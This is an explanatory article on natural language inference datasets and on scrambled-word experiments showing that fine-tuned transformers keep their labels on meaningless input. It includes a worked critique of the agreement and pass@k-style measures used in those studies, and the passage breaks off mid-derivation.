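# Natural language inference on scrambled sentences, and what it shows about learned shortcuts

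## What is natural language inference, and what does scrambling do to it?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Assuming the premise is true, the label is entailment if the hypothesis must also be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Since the 2000s, researchers have used NLI to test how much of a sentence's meaning a computer model captures. They reasoned that a model could hardly label pairs reliably without working out what both sentences mean.

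In 2021, several research groups put the words of these sentences in random order. The results were mostly gibberish, yet the best models of the time usually gave them the same label as the intact sentences. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the test in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* on large language models (LLMs) not specially trained for the task. With the words shuffled, the four models with public weights still kept 32 to 52% of their above-chance performance on one familiar dataset, and at most 27% on a harder one.

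A standard set of examples comes from the instructions Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave to the people who wrote the data for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may not be puppies and the premise doesn't mention a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

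These labels depend more on everyday judgement than on strict logic. If the premise is "A boat sank in the Pacific" and the hypothesis is "A boat sank in the Atlantic", the pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same boat, and neutral otherwise. Bowman and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

### The datasets

Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford NLI corpus, or SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are photo captions. Online crowd workers saw a caption without the photo and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people then chose a label. If at least three of the five annotators, including the hypothesis writer, agreed on a label, it became the gold label, the answer that counts as correct. All five agreed on only 58% of these pairs, so some of the gold labels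 are debatable even when the words are in their original order.

Because captions are short and concrete, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same method on ten kinds of text, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Their dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs and is the "familiar dataset" in the 2026 result above. Crowd workers wrote its hypotheses too. People who have to invent a false sentence quickly tend to do it in the same ways, such as adding a "not", so in both datasets the hypothesis alone contains clues to the answer.

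Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, is the harder dataset. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a target label, then immediately showed the writer a strong model's prediction for the hypothesis they wrote. If the prediction was correct, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first of three rounds of collection and ten times in the later ones. If it was wrong, other people checked that the writer's label was correct. Each round used a stronger model than the last. In one second-round example, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment, perhaps because nearly all the content words match, but the correct label is contradiction. The test sets consist entirely of verified failures, so easy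 tricks work poorly on ANLI, or at least the tricks that worked in 2019 do.

RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) is older and much smaller than the other datasets. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language tasks for comparing models, combined data from four earlier competitions into one set with about 2,500 training pairs from news and Wikipedia text. It also merged neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not entailment". Random guessing is therefore right about half the time on RTE and about a third of the time on the other datasets, so raw scores on RTE are not comparable with raw scores on the others.

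All of these are in English. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) built a Chinese counterpart, *OCNLI*, with about 56,000 pairs based on Chinese sources rather than translations. Their writers were 145 university students of Chinese or other languages, not crowd workers. For most of the data, the researchers had each student write up to three hypotheses per label, expecting the third to be less obvious than the first. When negation words turned out to mark contradictions here too, the researchers limited them in part of the data. In one telephone example, the premise is that today is Saturday and the hypothesis is that yesterday was Sunday, which is a contradiction without a "not". Scrambling experiments use OCNLI to check that the effect is not limited to English.

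### How a model arrives at a label

Three kinds of model come up again and again, and word order enters each of them differently.

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, and at each word it updates a list of numbers called its state. Each state depends on the one before it, so the order of the words can affect the result. The best-known type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose design helps it retain information from early in the sentence. In the 2015 system of Bowman and colleagues, one LSTM turned the premise into a list of 100 numbers, and an identical copy did the same for the hypothesis. A small classifier then used both lists to compute a probability for each label, and the system chose the most probable one.

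A fine-tuned encoder starts as a network already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took books and Wikipedia, hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained a network to guess them from the text on both sides. For NLI, the network receives the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the sentences. Each token enters as the sum of three vectors, which encode the token itself, the sentence it belongs to and its position in the sequence. The position vector supplies the word order. The network's layers mix information between all the tokens, and a final layer computes the label from the vector at the front marker. For the smaller BERT, this final layer adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the network's existing 110 million or so. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights,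 old and new, on labelled pairs. RoBERTa, which is used heavily in the 2021 experiments, is a close relative of BERT with a better training procedure.

An LLM usually gets no training on the dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis put each pair into a prompt that ended with an instruction to answer in one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction. For the models they ran themselves, they took whichever of the three words had the highest probability. Some commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, so for those they used the word the model wrote.

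### Bags of words and shortcuts

It is possible to do NLI with no word order whatever. A bag of words is a sentence treated as a collection of words, and the simplest model of this kind represents a sentence *s* with the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ by adding up one vector per word:

*v*(*s*) = *e*(*w*₁) + *e*(*w*₂) + … + *e*(*w*ₙ)

Because *v*(*s*) is a sum, shuffling the words in a sentence does not change it. A classifier that uses only *v*(*s*) must therefore give the same label after the shuffle, and it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog."

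On SNLI and MNLI, early models that ignored word order scored only about two points lower than LSTMs, which read the words in order. On SNLI in 2015, Bowman and colleagues reported 75.3% for a model that added up word vectors and 77.6% for an LSTM. On the main MNLI test set two years later, Williams and colleagues reported 64.8% for a bag of words and 66.9% for an LSTM that read in both directions. Always giving the most common label scores about 35%. Every model that Bowman and colleagues tried, including the LSTM, misclassified the premise "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" paired with the hypothesis "A soup bowl prepares a woman". BERT later reached 86.7% on MNLI, though that score alone does not show how much of the gain came from word order.

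High scores like these may come from a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach, because grass was a good enough sign of a cow in the training photos. Ordinary testing won't expose this. Test photos normally come from the same source as the training photos, so their cows stand on grass too, and the rule "find the grass" scores as well as the rule "find the cow". Telling the two rules apart requires pictures for which they give different answers.

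In NLI, a single word can serve as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a method for finding shortcuts automatically, report that "never" is associated with the contradiction label in MNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present as when it is absent. They caution that a pattern in the data only makes a shortcut possible, and that a separate experiment is needed to show that a particular model uses it. This caution applies to much of the field.

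Ignoring word order is also different from taking a shortcut. A model that ignores word order can still use the step from "dogs" to "animals", which is sound evidence for an entailment. Some shortcuts, on the other hand, depend on word order, for example the rule "if the hypothesis repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise, answer entailment".

### Changes after which no label applies

Scrambling is one way to separate the intended solution from the alternatives. It relies on the idea of a destructive transformation, which *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) defines. Let *f* be an ideal judge who assigns the correct label to every valid input *x*. A destructive transformation is a function π that turns *x* into a new input π(*x*) for which *f*(π(*x*)) is undefined, meaning that no label is correct.

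In most other tests that alter the input, the experimenter can predict the correct label. Paraphrasing the hypothesis should leave the label unchanged, and negating it should change the label. Many studies also make small edits meant to mislead a model, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, and the model does well if its answer stays the same. After a destructive transformation, however, an unchanged answer is worrying. Gupta and colleagues want a language system to ignore small changes but to recognise large ones and reject the input.

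One of their examples, from MNLI, has the premise "In reviewing this history, it's important to make some crucial distinctions." The hypothesis, "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past", follows from it. A fine-tuned RoBERTa gave entailment a probability of 0.99. Then they sorted the words of the hypothesis alphabetically: "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". The model still predicted entailment, with a probability of 0.97.

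Gupta and colleagues argue that neutral is not the correct answer for the sorted version, because the label applies to a sentence whose truth the premise leaves open, and the sorted string is not a sentence. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion from formal semantics, where understanding a sentence means knowing under what conditions it would be true. A random string of words has no such conditions, so nothing can entail it or contradict it. Shuffling may not always destroy the meaning, though, since people can sometimes piece a short sentence together again. The models in these experiments assign one of the labels to any string of words, with no option to reject it.

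### Three imaginary readers

Sinha and colleagues imagined three ways a model might respond when it must pick a label and none is correct. Model A treats scrambled text as meaningless and labels all of it neutral. Model B fails to interpret the text and spreads its answers evenly over the three labels. Model C is unaffected by the scrambling and gives each scrambled pair the label it gave the original.

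One MNLI pair has the premise "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants" and the hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants." Its gold label is entailment. Sinha and colleagues scrambled both sentences so that no word kept its place, and the hypothesis became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". Given the scrambled pair, the hypothetical Model A predicts neutral, Model B is equally likely to predict entailment, neutral or contradiction, and Model C repeats its original prediction of entailment. The real model in the experiment, a large RoBERTa, predicted entailment for both the original and the scrambled pair.

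Models A and B are both defensible. A follows the semantic theory as closely as three labels allow. B is closer to what Gupta and colleagues want from a reliable model, which is to choose at random and with low confidence. Model C behaves like a bag of words, giving a pair the same label in every word order, whether that label is right or wrong. According to Sinha and colleagues, the fine-tuned models of 2021 came closest to C but did not match it exactly.

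A model could behave like C for more than one reason, so the behaviour alone doesn't show what it has learned. A patient person could probably rebuild the hypothesis about the boats from its eight words, and perhaps a model does something similar. Another of their pairs suggests a simpler method. The premise is "He and his associates weren't operating at the level of metaphor", and the hypothesis is the same statement without the negation. RoBERTa labelled it a contradiction before and after scrambling. A model could get this right in any word order by checking whether the two sentences have nearly the same words and only one contains "n't", without working out who was operating at what level. An LLM might also have seen the pair and its gold label during training.

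## How often do fine-tuned transformers keep their answer?

In 2021, Gupta and colleagues found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept the same label for nearly four in five MNLI pairs after scrambling. They scrambled only the hypothesis in each pair. They ran most of their tests on RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the model's two standard sizes, with about 125 million weights. On intact sentences, it chose the gold label for 87.3% of MNLI pairs and 90.9% of SNLI pairs.

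### Changing only the word order

The researchers reordered each hypothesis in three ways. Sort puts the words in alphabetical order, Reverse puts them in backward order, and Shuffle puts them in random order. A random order can leave a phrase intact by chance, so they reshuffled until none of the original pairs of neighbouring words remained. The final punctuation mark always stayed in place.

On MNLI, the predicted label stayed the same after the change 79.1% of the time for Sort, 76.9% for Reverse and 79.4% for Shuffle (an average over five random shuffles). On SNLI, the figures were 82.6%, 75.1% and 81.1%. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would repeat its earlier answer about a third of the time.

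Agreement measures how often the model keeps its label, whether that label is right or wrong, but we can still calculate a minimum for the right ones. RoBERTa labelled 87.3% of the intact MNLI pairs correctly, and Shuffle changed its label for 20.6% of the pairs. Even if every change made a correct label wrong, RoBERTa still labelled 87.3 − 20.6 = 66.7% of the pairs correctly after the hypothesis was shuffled.

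The earlier example about making distinctions when reviewing history suggests how this could happen. The alphabetically sorted hypothesis still contains "distinctions", which is also in the premise, and "making", which matches "make". "Imperative" is close in meaning to "important" and "crucial", and "past" is related to "history". About the only match that depends on neighbouring words is "looking back" for "reviewing", and sorting puts five other words between "back" and "looking". A model that compared the two sentences word by word would therefore find nearly as much evidence for entailment after the sort as before it, though one example can't show that RoBERTa works this way.

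The same is true of some contradictions. In another MNLI pair, the premise is that approaches tended to differ among sectors, and the hypothesis is that they are the same in each sector. When the hypothesis was reversed to "sector each in same the is principle each to approaches specific", RoBERTa's probability for contradiction went from 99.96% to 99.94%. The premise still has "differ" and the hypothesis still has "same". Scrambling can even make the model slightly more certain. After a shuffle of the hypothesis "There is no clear beginning and end, it's a continuous cycle", RoBERTa's probability for entailment rose from 99.48% to 99.60%.

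The model's confidence in these examples is typical. Gupta and colleagues define confidence as the probability the model assigns to its chosen label, averaged over all pairs. It was 98.3% for intact MNLI pairs and still between 94% and 95% after Sort, Reverse and Shuffle, although it should be near 33% for a model that detected that the input was meaningless.

The pairs that kept their label can't account for all of this confidence either. Even if RoBERTa had been completely certain about the 79.4% of pairs whose label survived Shuffle, its confidence in the changed labels would still have to average about 75% to reach the overall average of 94.9%. So when scrambling changed the model's answer, the model was usually confident in both the old answer and the new one.

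### Changing the words as well

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues also removed or replaced words, which they chose by estimating how much each word mattered to the model's output. They used an approximation based on the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the gold label. This is faster than deleting one word at a time and checking how the output changes, which requires running the model again for every word.

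Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, its embedding. For every number in the list, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed slightly. The score of token *i*, with embedding **t**ᵢ and loss *L*, is

score(*i*) = **t**ᵢ · ∇*L*(**t**ᵢ)

The dot means we multiply each number in the embedding by the matching number in the gradient and add up the results. With an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.1), the score would be 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The score approximates the difference between the loss with the token present and the loss with its embedding set to zero. It would be exact if the loss changed in a straight line between those two points, but in a deep network it generally doesn't. The score is fast to compute because one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all the tokens.

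Gupta and colleagues treated tokens with higher scores as more important and altered the lowest-scoring half. Drop deletes these tokens, Replace swaps them for random tokens from the model's vocabulary, and Repeat overwrites them with copies of one of the most important tokens. In the paper's example of a gradient-based change, "The men are experts when it comes to electronics" becomes "the best are ora suit can comes to beans". The altered words include "men", "experts" and "electronics", which most people would probably call the important ones. The score estimates how much a token matters to the model's output, which can be quite different from how much it matters to a reader.

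All three changes affected RoBERTa's answers more than reordering did. On MNLI, agreement was 69.4% for Drop, 63.0% for Replace and 49.7% for Repeat. Drop is the most informative comparison with Shuffle because it leaves the remaining words in their original order. Deleting the half of the tokens that supposedly mattered least changed about 31% of the labels, while shuffling the whole hypothesis changed about 21%. Deletion and shuffling can't be measured in a common unit, so we can't infer exactly how much more the words mattered than their order, but the results fit a model that depends mainly on which words are present.

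Confidence again stayed high, at 94.0% for Drop, 94.8% for Replace and 90.5% for Repeat. One MNLI premise is about a man called Nash who came to a New Year's Eve party wearing only a diaper, and the hypothesis is "Nash had too many nasty pictures on Instagram." Repeat changed the hypothesis to "too had had too many many inst inst". RoBERTa labelled both versions neutral with a probability of 99.84%. Neutral is arguably the most defensible label for such a string, but the string hardly justifies that much certainty.

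On SNLI, agreement was 72.7% for Drop, 68.5% for Repeat and 51.9% for Replace. So whether random words or repeated words change more answers depends on the dataset. But on both datasets, each of the three reorderings left more labels unchanged than any of these three changes to the words.

### Larger models and other encoders

Gupta and colleagues also ran these tests on BERT-base and on the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have about 340 million and 355 million weights. The table shows the percent agreement of all four models on MNLI.

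| Change to the hypothesis | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| Reverse | 74.3 | 74.2 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Shuffle | 76.9 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| Drop | 61.8 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Replace | 56.5 | 59.8 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| Repeat | 45.2 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 50.0 |

Models with roughly three times as many weights were, if anything, more likely to keep their answer when the input stopped making sense. The large version kept its label more often in ten of the twelve comparisons, and both exceptions involved Reverse. Most of the gaps are only one to four points, and Gupta and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so I wouldn't rely much on any single gap.

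RoBERTa kept its label more often than the BERT of the same size in every row. It is also more accurate on intact text, scoring 87.8% on MNLI to BERT's 83.9% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis retrained the base versions of both in 2026. RoBERTa's higher accuracy evidently did not come with more sensitivity to word order.

The published averages are less reliable than these single figures. For BERT-base, Gupta and colleagues give an average of 80.5% over Sort, Reverse, Shuffle and CopySort, a fourth change that uses the sorted premise as the hypothesis, but the four separate results average 77.4%. For BERT-large, the published average of 80.0% matches the separate results. The published averages therefore suggest that BERT-large was slightly more sensitive to reordering than BERT-base, while the separate results indicate that it was less sensitive.

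That is a reason for caution about four other encoders, for which only averages are available. These models were trained on different tasks before fine-tuning. ALBERT was trained to detect whether two sentences were in the right order, and ELECTRA to detect tokens that another network had swapped in. SpanBERT was trained to predict hidden stretches of text, and BART to fill in missing stretches and restore the order of shuffled sentences, though not of shuffled words. The four models' average agreement over the same four changes ranged from about 79% to 81%, so the choice of task seems to have made little difference.

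### Shuffling one sentence in larger pieces

A second set of experiments tested whether the effect depends on breaking up every phrase. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) shuffled sentences as single words, pairs of words or groups of three. For example, shuffling "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" in groups of three can produce "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?", which is fairly easy to repair. Shuffling it as single words can produce "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?"

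They fine-tuned base-sized BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models on several GLUE tasks, two of which, RTE and QNLI, are forms of NLI. For RTE, they shuffled the hypothesis. QNLI pairs a question with a piece of text, and the label is "entailment" if the text contains the answer and "not entailment" if it doesn't. For this task, they shuffled only the question.

For each model, Pham and colleagues kept only the examples it had labelled correctly in their original form. They then removed random examples from the larger class until both labels were equally common. Every model therefore started at 100% accuracy, and guessing would score 50%. Balancing the labels matters because a model can use "not entailment" to reject nonsense. A model that did this for every shuffled sentence would get all the "not entailment" examples right and all the others wrong, and so would also score 50%.

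To compare tasks, they defined a word-order sensitivity score:

*s* = (100 − *p*) / (100 − *b*)

Here *p* is the percentage of correct answers that stay correct after the shuffle, and *b* is the percentage expected from guessing. A score of 0 means the model lost no correct answers, and a score of 1 means it fell to chance. When the researchers shuffled single words in RTE, 75.69% of the correct answers stayed correct, so the score is (100 − 75.69) / (100 − 50) = 24.31 / 50, or 0.49. For QNLI, 89.42% stayed correct, so the score is 10.58 / 50, or 0.21. The models lost about half of their advantage over guessing on RTE but only about a fifth on QNLI.

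The table gives the share of correct answers that the models kept after each shuffle, with the sensitivity score in brackets. All figures are averages over the three models and ten random shuffles.

| Task | Single words | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.69% (0.49) | 81.89% (0.36) | 85.18% (0.30) |
| QNLI | 89.42% (0.21) | 93.85% (0.12) | 95.32% (0.09) |

The models kept more of their answers when sentences were shuffled in larger pieces, which preserve more of the original phrases. They were therefore at least partly sensitive to word order, since a bag-of-words model would score 0 in all six cells. The same kinds of model also dropped almost to chance on CoLA, a GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

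Confidence hardly moved. Shuffling single words lowered the average from 0.81 to 0.80 on RTE and from 0.98 to 0.96 on QNLI.

In one QNLI example, the question is how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions, and the accompanying text gives the dates. RoBERTa predicted entailment with a score of 1.00. When the question was scrambled to "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?", it still predicted entailment, with a score of 0.96. Pham and colleagues also swapped just two nouns, which gave "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" That question is grammatical but has a different meaning, and the score was 0.99. Across the datasets, 94.31% of correct QNLI answers and 85.86% of correct RTE answers stayed the same after two nouns were swapped.

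An average over ten shuffles could hide a lot of switching, with each pair labelled correctly in some shuffles and not others. However, RoBERTa labelled 62.5% of the RTE set correctly in all of five random shuffles. It kept 80.76% of its correct RTE answers in a typical shuffle, so if each shuffle were an independent draw with those odds, only about 34% would stay correct in all five. Much seems to depend on the pair, with some labelled correctly in almost any order and others failing repeatedly.

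In QNLI, RoBERTa kept its answer through all five shuffles for 79.6% of the examples. Among the 2,500 examples labelled "entailment", it did so for 1,776, or 71%. "Not entailment" would have been a suitable answer for the shuffled versions of those 1,776, but RoBERTa answered "entailment" all five times.

The QNLI results are much more reliable than the RTE results. After filtering and balancing, RoBERTa's QNLI set had 5,000 examples, but its RTE set had only 144. With so few examples, the 95% margin of error for a single model and a single shuffle is about plus or minus seven points for scores in this range, which makes the effect of model size hard to judge. RoBERTa-large kept 73.85% of its correct RTE answers, seven points fewer than RoBERTa-base, which is the opposite of the trend in Gupta and colleagues' results. On QNLI, both sizes kept about 91%.

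Pham and colleagues repeated the test on ANLI, a dataset of examples that earlier models got wrong. They used a RoBERTa-base trained on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. With three labels, guessing scores 33.33%. RoBERTa-base kept 57.74% of its correct answers after shuffling, so its sensitivity score is 42.26 / 66.67, or 0.63. RoBERTa-large scored 0.68. Shuffling had a larger effect here than on RTE or QNLI, as one would expect if ANLI contains fewer easy clues, but the smaller model still kept more than a third of its advantage over guessing. The test used only the examples that the model had answered correctly before shuffling, which for RoBERTa-base was 51% of them, so the result covers only the easier part of ANLI.

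### Why these percentages don't form one ranking

Word order seems to matter less in QNLI (89.42%) than in RTE (75.69%). Pham and colleagues treated both tasks in the same way, so the comparison is reasonable, apart from the small RTE sample. The MNLI figure of 79.4% comes from a different kind of experiment, so MNLI can't be reliably ranked against the other two.

The most visible difference is that RTE has two labels and MNLI has three, so chance is lower on MNLI. The RTE figure is about 26 points above chance and the MNLI figure about 46, although the two percentages are less than four points apart. The sensitivity score corrects for the difference in chance level.

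The two studies' percentages aren't corrected for differences in how the examples were chosen. Gupta and colleagues included every sentence pair, whether or not the model had labelled it correctly, and counted any unchanged label as agreement. Pham and colleagues included only pairs the model had labelled correctly. Models are probably less certain, on average, about the pairs they get wrong, so those labels should change more easily, and leaving them out should raise the percentage that stay the same. The shuffles also differ in strength. Gupta and colleagues allowed no two neighbouring words from the original to stay together, while Pham and colleagues accepted any order that differed from the original.

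Finally, it matters which text the researchers scramble. In both of these experiments, the model could still compare the scrambled text with an intact one. Sinha and colleagues scrambled both sentences. Their most striking figure, 98.7% of MNLI examples, counts every example for which the model gave the gold label to at least one of many scrambled versions.

A later result on RTE shows how much the test design can matter. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words of both the premise and the hypothesis and measured accuracy on all the examples, including those the model had got wrong before. RoBERTa-base fell from 70.8% to 57.2%, so it kept about 35% of its lead over guessing (7.2 of 20.8 points). By Pham and colleagues' method, the same type of model kept about 62% on the same dataset. Random variation may explain some of the gap, since RTE's validation set has only 277 examples,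 but either percentage could mislead readers if quoted without the method.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran this test on three other fine-tuned encoders. BERT-base fell from 64.0% to 58.4%, and XLM-R-base, which was trained on text in many languages, fell from 59.2% to 54.1%. ModernBERT-base, a recent redesign of BERT, fell from 58.7% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. This drop is weak evidence of progress towards a model that needs word order, because ModernBERT scored less than nine points above chance even on the intact sentences.

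## What would chance look like, and how should agreement be measured?

Sinha and colleagues (2021) scrambled every MNLI test pair 100 times and counted a pair if RoBERTa-large gave the gold label to at least one version. This produced the 98.7% figure in their abstract, which is lower than random guessing would have scored.

### A hundred scrambles per pair

The researchers fine-tuned each English model on MNLI, then scrambled both the premise and the hypothesis of every test pair. Every word had to move from its original place, but neighbouring words could end up side by side again, which Gupta and colleagues had ruled out in their shuffles.

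To get 100 different scrambled versions of each sentence, the researchers left out pairs in which either sentence had fewer than six words. Five different words have only 44 orders in which every word moves, while six have 265. This left 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs in the main MNLI set, but only 3,697 of the 9,842 in SNLI's development set. Among pairs that the models had originally labelled correctly, shorter sentences kept the gold label slightly more often, so leaving them out probably makes the models look a little more sensitive to word order than they are.

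A scrambled version counts as accepted if the model gives it the gold label. For pair *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the share of its 100 versions that the model accepts. Four measures summarise these shares:

- Ω-max is the share of pairs with *a*ᵢ > 0, meaning at least one accepted version.
- Ω-rand is the share of pairs with *a*ᵢ > 1/3, meaning at least 34 accepted versions out of 100.
- P-c is the average of *a*ᵢ over the pairs that the model labelled correctly before scrambling.
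- P-f is the average of *a*ᵢ over the pairs that it labelled wrongly before scrambling, leaving out those with no accepted version.

Suppose there were only four pairs, with ten scrambles each. The model labels two of the original pairs correctly and accepts nine and three of their scrambles, respectively. It labels the other two wrongly and accepts four and none. Ω-max is 75%, because three of the four pairs have at least one accepted scramble. Ω-rand is 50% and P-c is 60%. P-f is 40% because it excludes the fourth pair, which has no accepted scrambles. Including that pair would lower P-f to 20%.

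The table gives the transformers' results in percent. BART-large is about as accurate as RoBERTa-large, and DistilBERT is a small network trained to imitate BERT. For the Chinese dataset OCNLI, the researchers trained and tested a RoBERTa model on Chinese pairs. They also tested recurrent and convolutional networks.

| Model and test set | Accuracy, intact | Ω-max | Ω-rand | P-c | P-f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
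| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 90.6 | 98.7 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 38.3 |
| BART-large, MNLI | 90.2 | 98.9 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 39.3 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 80.0 | 96.8 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 87.9 | 98.8 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 39.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, ANLI round 1 | 45.6 | 89.7 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 28.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, ANLI round 2 | 27.1 | 88.9 | 35.9 | 46.5 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, ANLI round 3 | 26.8 | 90.2 | 39.7 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
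| RoBERTa-large, OCNLI | 78.4 | 98.8 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 33.9 |

The Chinese figures are close to the MNLI ones, so the effect is not a quirk of English.

### What a guesser would score

In a footnote, Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that Ω-max approaches 100% as the number of scrambles grows, and say that this is why they stopped at 100. They don't calculate what a guesser would score at 100, but the calculation is short. A model that picks one of three labels at random misses the gold label with probability 2/3 each time. The chance that it finds the gold label at least once is

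1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰

The subtracted term is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the guesser's Ω-max is effectively 100%. It would be 98.3% with only ten scrambles per pair and 98.8% with eleven.

We can do the same for each of the researchers' three imaginary readers. In the table, we assume that each reader matches RoBERTa-large's accuracy on intact pairs and that the three labels are equally common.

| Reader | Ω-max | Ω-rand | P-c | P-f |
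|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always neutral | 33 | 33 | 33 | 100 |
| B, guesses | 100 | 48 | 33 | 33 |
| C, repeats its label | 90.6 | 90.6 | 100 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.7 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 38.3 |

Ω-max makes the guesser look less sensitive to word order than the model that ignores word order completely. Ω-rand is a better measure, since RoBERTa's 79.4% is well above the guesser's 48%. Model A's P-f is 100% only because of how P-f is defined. Among the pairs Model A labels wrongly, only those with a neutral gold label have any accepted versions, and Model A accepts every version of those.

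A low Ω-max is just as hard to interpret, because any model that gives all scrambled text the same label, such as contradiction, scores about a third.

The same difficulty arises in tests of LLM reasoning, which often report pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as *k* grows for any *p* above zero. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a model that solved every question in a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, given 8,192 attempts at each. They propose counting a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the attempts succeed, which is nearly the same idea as Ω-rand with an adjustable threshold.

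They also prove that pass@*k* is a weighted average of this stricter measure over all thresholds, where threshold τ has weight *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. Ω-max with 100 scrambles is in effect pass@100, which puts more than 99% of the weight on thresholds below 5%. Ω-max is therefore almost the same for a model that accepts 10% of the scrambles of every pair as for one that accepts 90%.

This happened in one of Sinha and colleagues' own comparisons. On MNLI and SNLI, Ω-max was almost the same whether they scrambled both sentences or only the hypothesis, but the average number of accepted versions was higher when they left the premise intact.

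### When a wrong answer becomes right

Scrambling sometimes turned a wrong answer into the gold label, which Sinha and colleagues treat as one of their main findings. On the first round of ANLI, RoBERTa-large labelled 45.6% of the intact pairs correctly, but gave the gold label to at least one scramble of 89.7% of them. The researchers describe this as a drastic improvement in how well the model generalises to a new dataset, but add that finding the right scramble requires knowing the gold label in advance.

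Chance accounts for most of this. A guesser would flip practically every wrong answer at least once in 100 tries, and would have a P-f of 33.3%. RoBERTa-large's P-f on MNLI is 38.3%, and even that is probably too high, because the definition leaves out pairs with no accepted version. The model first mislabelled 9.4% of the pairs, and 1.3% of all pairs had no accepted version. If the 1.3% were all among the 9.4%, the average over every mislabelled pair would be 38.3 × 8.1 / 9.4 = 33.0%. (This and the next two estimates assume that the accuracy and the other measures cover the same pairs.)

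For ANLI, we can estimate how often the model gave the gold label to a single scrambled pair. In round 1, it got 45.6% of the intact pairs right and gave the gold label to 39.2% of their scrambled versions, which contributes 17.9 points. The flipped pairs make up 44.1% to 54.4% of the set, depending on which pairs had no accepted version. The model gave the gold label to 28.6% of their scrambled versions, which adds 12.6 to 15.6 points. The total is 30 to 33%, which is no better than guessing and far below the 45.6% on intact pairs, so scrambling removed what little ability the model had on ANLI rather than helping it generalise.

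### The right answers that survive

Sinha and colleagues did consider whether the models had simply been lucky, but they tested this through the models' confidence. They reasoned that a model that was guessing would spread its probabilities evenly over the labels, and measured the spread by the entropy

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃)

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of the three labels. *H* is about 1.10 when the three are equal and 0 when one of them is 1. On MNLI and SNLI, the entropy for accepted scrambles was low, so the models were confident. That rules out a model that is visibly unsure, but a model could also be confident in a different label after each scramble. Its accepted versions would have low entropy too, and it would still be right only a third of the time.

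P-c is better evidence because it depends on how often the gold label comes back. Suppose a model's answers to scrambled text have nothing to do with the pair in front of it. It answers entailment, neutral and contradiction with frequencies *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, which add up to 1. If the three labels are equally common among the pairs it first got right, then

P-c = *q*₁/3 + *q*₂/3 + *q*₃/3 = 1/3

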